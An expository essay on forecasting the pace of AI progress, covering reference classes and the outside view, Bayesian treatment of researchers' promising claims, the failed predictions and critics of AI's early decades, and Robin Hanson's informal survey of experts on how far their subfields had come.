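# Predicting the Pace of AI from Its Slow History and from Present Promise

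## Three kinds of evidence about how fast AI will progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting means estimating when machines will gain new abilities, and in particular when they will match people at everything. Researchers, philosophers and journalists have made such forecasts since before the field had a name, and they have erred in both directions. The field's founders expected quick success and did not get it. Later sceptics predicted that human-level machines were centuries away, and at least one of them has since publicly explained his mistake.

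Forecasts usually target human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but definitions vary. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, mean a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a human's. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks, which is a less demanding standard if the range is narrow. The wording of a question can also change forecasts substantially. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, describes a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave even odds that within 44 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Other researchers, asked when every occupation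 could be fully automated, gave even odds of it happening within 121 years.

Many forecasts also rely on compute, the number of calculations used to train or run an AI system. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that the human brain performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30, which makes 10^24 FLOP in all. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023.

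### The three arguments

Most reasoning about the pace of AI is a version of one of three arguments.

The slow-record argument is that AI will continue to advance slowly because it has done so for decades. *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008) gives a thoughtful version. Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who had programmed football-playing robots and studied machine learning before he moved to quantum computing. He came away with the impression that the field was making exciting progress but still had an enormous distance to cover. He guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", barring surprises. He also objected to the idea that a field must be either failing or on course to reach its final goal within our lifetimes, which is fair, because steady progress is compatible with a distant goal. But the argument uses past speed to predict future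 speed, which may depend on things that are changing, such as money, the number of researchers and compute.

The promise argument reaches the opposite conclusion, that success is near because current work looks promising. Some people who make it can give a mechanism for the step that matters, or name a result that would show the approach had failed. Without either, the argument is handwaving. An argument that looks quantitative can still contain handwaving. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an expert who predicts that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, and who uses Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to work out the date. The date is only as reliable as the expert's belief that this much power will lead to AI, and Moore's law is no evidence for that belief. Erdil recounts that the inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned similarly in 1999.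 He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations per second, applied Moore's law and got human-level AI in 2029. A forecast with a gap in its argument can still come true, but other people have no reason to believe it until someone supplies the missing step.

The missing-theory argument is that nobody has a theory of intelligence, so success is far off. Fisher and Severini trace one form of it to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, who held in the 1980s that nobody had good enough theories of "intelligence" and "consciousness" to build either from scratch. Aaronson's version was more practical. People who work on very hard mathematical problems learn to ask which easier question they must answer first, and for human-level AI there were plenty of easier questions that nobody could answer.

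Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, replied in the comments under Aaronson's post that not knowing how to build AI doesn't mean knowing it is a long way off. We know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, so we can be fairly sure there is no shortcut, but nobody understands AI well enough to rule one out. Fifteen years later, in *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson accepted much of this. He had thought that "for all I know, it might take thousands of years" was a statement of radical uncertainty, but in practice he had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, not on those who predicted that things would stay the same. He added that AI had progressed even though researchers still do not understand why deep learning (the training of large neural networks) works, at least not well enough to predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

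A missing theory does affect how precisely anyone can date success. Armstrong and colleagues separate problems that can be solved by grind, meaning enough work and resources, from problems that need a new idea. Managers can predict reasonably well how long grind will take, but predicting when someone will have a new idea is much harder. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers that was still unresolved when they wrote. If human-level AI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, estimates of its date should have wide error bars on both sides, but the need for new ideas does not imply a late date.

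### The inside view and the outside view

The slow-record argument is a rough form of what psychologists call the outside view. *Beware the 'inside view'*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, gives the standard illustration. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team as slightly below average, yet his own private estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team took another eight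 years to finish.

The team had taken the inside view, which means they forecast from the details and mechanisms of their own case, such as how many chapters remained and how fast the first ones had gone. Fox's second answer was based on the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases and setting aside the details of the present one. The similar cases are called the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in them. The forecast starts from the base rate, and Kahneman recommends then adjusting it for whatever is special about the case.

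He also admits that the close match between forecast and outcome was a fluke, so the story illustrates the general claim but does little to prove it. The claim has wider support. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. By 2005 the American Planning Association was encouraging planners to use reference classes for non-routine projects, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

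It is harder to say whether this applies to AI, because many teams had written curricula before Kahneman's, but nobody had built human-level AI before the people forecasting it. Kokotajlo (2021), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, quotes a colleague who argued that forecasters have to rely on the outside view because no one has seen an AGI take off. Kokotajlo thought this was a reason not to rely on it, since the outside view works best when there are many past cases to count. He also complained that people had come to use the term for trend lines, deference to surveys, gut feeling and suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction, all of which then benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. His lists of things people call the outside view and things they call the inside view both include the same well-known model of AI timelines.

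### How people arrive at predictions

Armstrong and colleagues use a finer classification that sorts AI predictions by content into dates and outcomes, scenarios (if this happens, that will follow), plans (do this and you will get AI), and general statements about obstacles or the field. They also list six methods people use to make predictions, and most forecasters mix several.

A causal model predicts what the facts of a situation will produce, as a physicist does with momentum and energy. Few people understand the causes of technical progress well enough to do this for AI. Erdil attempts something close to this by reasoning from the brain's resources, the supply of training data and how hard it is to tell a system whether it has succeeded at a task.

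A non-causal model, or trend extrapolation, extends a past pattern without explaining what drives it. The method's great success is Moore's law, and its weak point is the choice of curve. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, a forecaster who favours S-curves (growth that speeds up and then levels off), fitted one to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at about 72% of people. In the United States it has reached about 92%. Modis had called the figure notional, but it shows how a cautious-looking curve can be wrong. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a pattern by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone a little differently. Moore's law does well on this test, since it is hard to imagine a modern technological civilisation in which computers did not keep improving. They are more critical of a model by the economist Robin Hanson that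 dates the next great transformation of humanity from the timing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry, because a different climate or less coal in Europe could have shifted those dates a great deal.

They list the outside view as a separate method, and complain that people who use it for AI rarely justify grouping the cases together, beyond saying that the cases look alike. Philosophical arguments are also common, and range from claims that AI is impossible to more useful attempts to identify a problem that someone will have to solve.

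The remaining evidence is the judgement of experts and non-experts. Nearly every AI forecast uses expert judgement to fill gaps, and it can be the best tool available. But research on expertise has found that performance depends mainly on the kind of task, and drops sharply when experts get no quick feedback on their errors. Someone who predicts AI in 20 years must wait that long for feedback. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 dated predictions from 1950 to 2012 and found no sign that experts differed from non-experts. Leaving out dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The researchers put more trust in explicit models, such as Kurzweil's model of steadily improving computers. When nine volunteers assessed the predictions he had made in 1999 for 2009, they judged 42% true or weakly true, which the researchers call impressive for claims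 that specific. An assessment that Kurzweil himself had commissioned scored him much higher, at 102 out of 108.

### When a promising claim is evidence

Suppose a laboratory announces that its new approach looks very promising. How far should this raise anyone's estimate that a breakthrough is near? Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer. Write B for "a breakthrough is near" and E for the evidence:

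P(B given E) = P(E given B) × P(B) / [P(E given B) × P(B) + P(E given not B) × P(not B)]

P(B) is the prior, the probability before seeing the evidence. The rule compares how often the evidence appears when a breakthrough is near with how often it appears when one is not.

An invented example shows how much that comparison matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 periods in the history of various technologies came just before a breakthrough, so the prior is 10%. Promising claims appeared in all 100 of those periods, but also in 90% of the other 900, because researchers always need funding and usually believe in their work. A breakthrough therefore followed in 100 of the 910 periods with promising claims, so hearing such a claim raises the probability from 10% to about 11%.

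Now suppose the researchers name a test in advance, which an approach passes with probability 0.8 when a breakthrough is near and 0.1 when it is not. The approach passes in 80 of the 100 periods when a breakthrough is near and in 90 of the other 900. A pass raises the probability that a breakthrough is near to 80/170, or 47%, and a failure lowers it to about 2%. The researchers may be equally enthusiastic in both examples.

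More announcements add little evidence. Ten independent claims of the weak kind would raise the 10% to about 24%, but claims about AI are seldom independent, since a single new result or flow of investment tends to prompt many at once.

The result in the example depends heavily on the 0.1, the chance that a machine could pass the test without any breakthrough, and this chance is easy to get wrong. Before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, some people thought that a computer would need something like general intelligence to win the world chess championship. Yudkowsky argues that the win was some evidence of progress in AI but mostly evidence that chess is easier than people had thought, because the program's techniques did not carry over to much else. If the chance of passing without a breakthrough is 0.5 instead of 0.1, a pass raises the probability only to 15%.

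Real forecasts of AI look much like the weak kind of claim. Over a third of the predictions that Armstrong and colleagues examined put AI between 15 and 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts and non-experts both did this, as did the people whose deadlines had already passed. A prediction that people make about equally often in every decade is not evidence of which decade they are in.

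The same goes for pessimism. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was in charge of the first one. Yudkowsky uses these stories to argue that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the achievement is fifty years away or two. He chose two cases in which the pessimist was wrong, so they cannot establish how often such pessimism is mistaken, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. But if sceptics say it in both situations, it is weak evidence of how far away the achievement is.

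### What a base rate needs

The 10% prior in the example was made up. In a real forecast, the prior should come from a base rate, which requires something to count. Fox could count curriculum teams because each one either finished or gave up, but AI has no agreed unit like this.

The choice of unit can by itself determine the forecast. Suppose a system's score on a test of human work rises from 1% to 2% in a year. A forecaster who assumes the score will keep rising by one percentage point a year will expect it to take 98 more years to reach 100%, while one who assumes it will keep doubling every year will expect it to take less than six. Erdil points out that test scores have repeatedly failed to follow straight lines over time, which is a reason to doubt the 98-year forecast but does not show that the score will keep doubling.

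It is also unclear which abilities to score. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng listing what AI could and could not do at the time. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were the abilities people cared about by 2025. A measure based on it would have missed most of the progress that followed. Compute is far easier to count, but it is an input to AI, so forecasters still have to work out what abilities a given amount will produce.

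Choosing a reference class is a separate difficulty. Hajek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* explains that the same event can belong to many classes, and its probability can change with the class chosen. An airline passenger, for example, could look up the crash rate for all aircraft, for the model or for the airline. The candidate classes differ more for human-level AI, which might belong with ambitious research programmes, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, inventions such as the aeroplane, or the handful of changes on the scale of farming and industry.

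Fisher and Severini argue that much of the disagreement over AI's future is about this kind of choice. Kurzweil looks at all of history back to the Big Bang and finds acceleration. Many economists look at recent decades and find productivity growth slowing, and one estimate is that the yield of research effort halves about every 13 years. Knowing more about neural networks would not settle which stretch of the past is the right comparison. Kokotajlo allows that a forecaster might reasonably decide that AGI has no good reference class and turn to other methods. That forecaster will still need a prior and will have to explain where it came from.

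## The promises of 1956 to 1973 and the critics who doubted them

Past forecasts about AI are an obvious source for a base rate. They begin with the field's founders, several of whom expected machines to match people within a few decades. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and puts the peak of the optimism between 1956 and 1973. He also found that later writers have exaggerated some of it, so the original statements are worth checking.

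### What the founders predicted

At the banquet of an operations research conference in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Simon, a social scientist who had become one of the first AI researchers, had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and the two published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

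He added that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Simon could point to working programs that were impressive for such a young field. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The paper is still a good guide to what they could do. The Logic Theorist, which Simon and Newell wrote with Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. A group at Los Alamos had a program that played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board, and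 by 1957 an IBM computer had played two "passable amateur games" on a full one. Over the next few years, Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, and a program by Herbert Gelernter proved theorems from Euclid.

The mathematician I. J. Good went further than Simon and gave dates. In 1959, as Muehlhauser reports, he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 13 to 30 years. The guess assumed that someone would manage it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems of science. He argued that evolution had taken billions of years to produce animals but only about a million to produce the human form, so the hard part was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought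 that going from the lizard to a baby, and from a baby to Newton, would mostly be a matter of expense. He had no account of how to build the lizard, which was the step that mattered. By 1970 he had moved his estimate back sixteen years, to 1994, give or take ten years.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, made vaguer predictions. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

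Part of this confidence came from a belief about chess. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first researchers thought that understanding the essence of great chess would mean understanding the core of human intellectual behaviour, and that they could then apply the same principles elsewhere. The history adds that nobody seems to have paid attention to all the brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional. Deep Blue's win, thirty years after Simon's deadline, showed how mistaken the belief was.

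### Two quotations that need their context

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers on AI quote this sentence more than almost any other from the period. Muehlhauser points out that it comes from a passage about how people and machines would divide work. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as handling rough physical environments, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so it is unclear whether he was predicting human-level AI. But comparative advantage leaves work for people even when machines can do all of it, so Simon may still have meant the sentence literally.

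The other quotation is less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later still called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could roam the moon for months, although one historian says it could barely manage a straight corridor.

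Minsky later said that at the time he had really agreed with a joke by his colleague John McCarthy, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find anyone making this joke before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered being more cautious than he was. Even so, the quotation in *Life* is too unreliable to use as a data point.

### What everyone else thought

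Many people disagreed with the optimists from the start. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote a letter calling the 1957 predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and Simon and Newell (1958) answered it point by point in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. That left perhaps 15 years for people and computers to think in partnership, and Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

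Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, helped organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. Yet at a panel discussion in 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, whose parts had no simple functions that could be described separately. He thought people might find such a machine very difficult to invent. At the same panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, who admitted that he was no expert on computers. Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

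The best evidence of what the whole field believed is a survey from 1972 of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They said when they expected computing systems with adult human-level intelligence:

| Expected wait | Share of respondents | Period this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | by 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
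| More than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) No such system existed by 2022, so nearly three in five respondents predicted it too early. But the largest group did not, and the median answer was between 20 and 50 years, much more cautious than Simon's or Good's forecasts. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Muehlhauser adds that most early AI papers give no timeline, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. If so, the published forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was.

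### The first-step fallacy

The most useful criticism came from people who asked why early successes repeatedly led to no further progress. One of them, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, had worked on machine translation. Programmers could easily build a mechanical dictionary that replaced words in one language with words in another, and they solved many other problems in the first year. Many of them came to feel that a working system was close. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes at length, Bar-Hillel explained that this was an illusion, because the many problems they had solved were the simplest ones and the "few" that remained were very hard.

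A count of solved problems can be misleading about how much work remains. Suppose a task consists of 100 problems, of which 90 take a week each and 10 take two years each, and a team starts with the easy ones. After 90 weeks the team has solved 90% of the problems but done only about 8% of the work, and the rest will take another twenty years.

This is the first-step fallacy, the mistake of taking an early success as proof that the same method will reach the final goal. The name was in use by 1982, when *Fortune* magazine applied it to AI's past. Dreyfus had already made the point in reply to two AI researchers who defined progress as displacement towards the ultimate goal. He said that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

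He argued that several parts of the field had followed the same sequence of dramatic success and then unexpected difficulty. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on translation over ten years and had mainly learned how complicated syntax and meaning are. Gelernter had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Simon and Newell's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions, had reported in 1959 that the best estimates put a reliable machine for reading print five years away, but that deadline passed without one.

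Dreyfus also had an explanation. A strong chess player notices that a rook is undefended, or that something interesting is going on in one corner of the board, and only then works through moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Simon and Newell themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, so people could not be finding the rook by checking every possibility. Programs could only count out. That was enough for checkers, where captures are forced and a program can look as many as twenty moves ahead, but not for chess. He thought language and problem solving also required more than counting out, because people use context to resolve ambiguity and can see which features of a problem are essential. If he was right, more work on the same kind of program would not help. He concluded that real progress would require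 an entirely different sort of computer, whose only known prototype was the brain.

AI researchers reacted badly to this criticism. In 1968 Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" that examined whether Simon had hidden his difficulties. The argument about first steps has an obvious limit, since some first steps do lead all the way. The fallacy lies only in treating the step as proof. To know which kind of step they are looking at, forecasters need to know how the difficulty grows as the task gets larger.

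### Combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, for an outsider's opinion of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found widespread disappointment with the previous 25 years and said one general cause was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion.

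The explosion occurs because a program that has *b* options at every step and looks *d* steps ahead has *b* to the power *d* paths to examine. With ten options a step, that is 10^5 paths, or 100,000, at a depth of five, and 10^20 at a depth of twenty. A computer that examines a million paths a second would take a tenth of a second to search to a depth of five and about three million years to search to a depth of twenty.

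A faster computer helps little. With ten choices at each step, a computer that is a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time, because three more steps multiply the number of paths by a thousand. This is why Lighthill wrote that, in programs for proving theorems, the combinatorial explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from more computing power. It is also why a small demonstration can be very bad evidence, since a method that works perfectly when searching five steps ahead can be useless at twenty.

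A program can make the search manageable by ignoring most of the options. If a rule of thumb, which AI researchers call a heuristic, can reduce the ten options to the best two at each step, depth twenty needs only about a million paths and the search takes a second. Success then depends on where the heuristic comes from. Lighthill found that programs worked when, and only when, their developers had put in a large amount of human knowledge about the particular problem. His example of success was DENDRAL, a program that used extensive chemical knowledge to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He considered this a serious setback for anyone hoping for general intelligence, since the intelligence in such a program came from people.

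This argument is stronger than the first-step fallacy because it gives a mechanism. Its weakness is the assumption that people must supply the heuristic. Lighthill did consider machines that learn, but thought they could learn to recognise speech only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. Machines later learned much better heuristics. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go against itself and learned to evaluate positions by recognising patterns.

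Respected scientists were still writing to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised his readers to compare past predictions with actual results before believing the new ones. This was the outside view, and neither advance had arrived by its predicted date.

Lighthill's own predictions have a mixed record. He considered handwriting recognition completely out of reach and doubted that versatile machine translation would become commercially valuable, but both are now ordinary products. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he forecast that over the next 25 years automation research would become ordinary engineering, computer models of the brain would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the general-purpose robot building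 that was supposed to connect the two. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy observed that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. The report nevertheless led the British government to end support for AI research in all but two universities.

### Names that assume the answer

Drew McDermott, himself an AI researcher, complained about how his colleagues labelled their work. In a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he imagined a programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. The name assumes what the programmer ought to demonstrate, and it may mislead the programmer most of all. McDermott suggested calling the loop something like G0034 instead, and then trying to convince people that G0034 understands anything. He objected similarly to the name of the General Problem Solver, Simon and Newell's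 program of the late 1950s, which solved puzzles about as hard as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river.

Armstrong and colleagues take an example from the philosopher John Searle's criticisms of AI. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, accepted typed commands about a simulated table of blocks. It could respond correctly to a request to pick up a big red block, and its vocabulary included "red", "big" and "pick up". If its author had replaced each of these labels with a random string, the program would have worked just as well on its table. The labels gave the false impression that it knew what red things and picking up are in general.

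Under Bayes' rule, an impressive name is no evidence that a program has an ability, because a programmer can choose the name whether or not the program has it. McDermott's test removes the name, so people have to judge the program by what it does, but the test does not show that the ability is missing. He was equally critical of the field as a whole, and wrote in the same year that it had always been on the border of "crackpottery".

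### Could anyone have told who was right?

Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge, without hindsight, whom a careful reader should have believed at the time. They concluded that the Dartmouth proposal, in which the founders set out their plans in 1955, would have seemed more reliable than Dreyfus, even though the critics now look perceptive and the founders naive.

The proposal asked for ten people to work for two months and predicted a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The forecast was badly wrong, but it had most of the features of a good one. McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and IBM's Nathaniel Rochester, who wrote it, were as close to experts as the subject had. Several had built machines or programming tools, so they had direct feedback on what computers could do. They broke the problem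 into parts and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. They also had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and these problems looked similar. Computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people had been able to do, and nobody yet had reason to suspect that ordinary English would be harder.

Dreyfus, by contrast, was a philosopher with no background in computing who flatly contradicted the experts and compared them to alchemists. Philosophy had contributed little to AI outside logic. His paper did have some signs of quality, since he knew the field's recent work well and made many testable claims. But Armstrong and colleagues think a reader in 1965 would have been justified in finding him implausible, and that most outsiders who argue like this are wrong.

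Muehlhauser is less sure that the truth was so hard to see. He had expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents, but when he read Dreyfus's 1965 paper he found it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers had hardly answered it and had often misrepresented it when they did. He guesses that if he had studied the question for under 15 hours in the 1960s, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't know this, because he already knew what happened next when he read the paper.

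Even in 1955 a reader had some reasons for doubt. Armstrong and colleagues note that the early successes might have been the easy ones, and that the IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected human-level AI on such a machine had to believe that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence. The founders stated their expectations with too little doubt, and Dreyfus made the same mistake in the other direction. He suggested that computers might already be near their limit and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent ones. Digital computers later did well at the tasks he had discussed, including chess, where they beat the world champion largely by counting out possible moves.

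### The boom that promised less

A second wave of enthusiasm began in the early 1980s, this time for expert systems, programs that store the rules specialists use in a narrow field. One called R1 configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

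People often count this as the second time AI broke its promises, but Muehlhauser thinks the promises were mostly about useful narrow products. He cites a collection of forecasts that contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. All three were based on extrapolating computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Many researchers were openly worried about the excitement. Minsky was among those who told *Fortune* that the technology was largely twenty years old and had become practical because computers were cheaper. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which McDermott and other researchers warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster. Investors who lost money on expert systems had good reason to complain, but forecasters should count very few failed predictions of human-level AI from this period.

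### From failed promises to a forecast

Until human-level AI exists, every deadline set for it will pass unmet, however close the technology is. The failure of such promises since the 1950s is therefore not enough to show, as a sceptic might argue, that today's will fail too. In 2012 the record of failed deadlines would have looked the same whether the real wait was twenty years or a thousand.

Suppose that in 1957 a forecaster gave a 20% chance each to human-level AI arriving by 1967, between 1967 and 2007, between 2007 and 2057, between 2057 and 2157, and later or never. When 1967 passed without it, the first possibility disappeared and the other four rose equally, to 25% each. The failure of Simon's predictions was also a good reason to trust Simon less. But a forecaster who stops trusting him should return to what they would have believed without him, which need not be that AI is far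 away.

The failures are better evidence about the methods of the time. By 1973 researchers had good evidence that hand-written rules and search would not scale up to general intelligence, and they could explain why. But neither the evidence nor the explanation automatically applied to other methods. In May 2024 Wollowski revisited the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation and judged that neural networks outperformed people in all but problem solving. AI systems have since become much better at problem solving too. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached a gold-medal score on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

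A better version of the sceptic's argument relies on the habit of predicting that AI is about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) report in *How We're Predicting AI* that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

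There is modest evidence for the twenty-year habit. About two thirds of the predictions fall outside the ten-year band, so "AI is always twenty years away" is an exaggeration. The 15 predictions that had already failed are also a biased sample, since a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 22 years away. Armstrong also had to reduce each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint when someone gave a range, and had to judge whether "within thirty years" meant thirty years or fifteen.

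Muehlhauser raises a more basic objection about where the forecasts came from. He sorted a widely used collection of 65, which grew out of the same search that Armstrong and Sotala drew on. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Together, these three groups made about 70% of the forecasts. People who talk to each other, or who answer the same interviewer in the same year, do not provide independent evidence of a habit lasting sixty years. The people who searched for the forecasts also belonged to the same social circles as many of the futurists, and might have found quite different forecasts if they had come from machine learning.

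The 1972 survey supports him, since its respondents' predictions did not cluster around twenty years. Armstrong and colleagues also concede in a footnote that experts who choose to publish predictions may differ from the rest of their field.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, ask whether recent progress has "genuinely broken the pattern or merely shifted it". They have in mind a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That was 24 years ahead, just inside the traditional band. The 2022 survey had given 2060, which was 38 years ahead and well outside it. If researchers always said "twenty years", their date would have become one year later between the two surveys. Instead it became thirteen years earlier, so the old habit probably doesn't explain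 the change. The record of the 1960s can't settle whether 2047 is a good estimate.

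## Robin Hanson's survey and the forecast of centuries

Robin Hanson tried to estimate directly how much of the distance to its goal AI had covered, which a missed deadline doesn't show. Hanson, an economist, worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI, where the other talks made him think about how far the field had come in the 21 years since he had spoken at a major AI conference.

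In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson describes the most impressive demonstration he saw there, a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 27% of the sentences as true and 8% as describing something that mattered in the video. He thought this was good for such a hard problem. He guessed that over twenty years the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from their starting point to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration.

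A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Until 2017, Hanson put the same question to experts he met at workshops and private events. He asked how far their subfield had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human level, and whether progress was speeding up.

| Year | Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
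| 2012 | Hanson and a few others | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not reported |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not reported |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level at the start | Not reported |
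| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not reported |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level at the start, now beyond it | Not reported |
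| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not reported |

Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a list of conditions, as in making a timetable without clashes. Computers were already good at it in the 1990s. Peter Norvig, an AI researcher, agreed with Cardie and Faltings in 2014. He said that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable, but that deeper question answering still needed much more progress.

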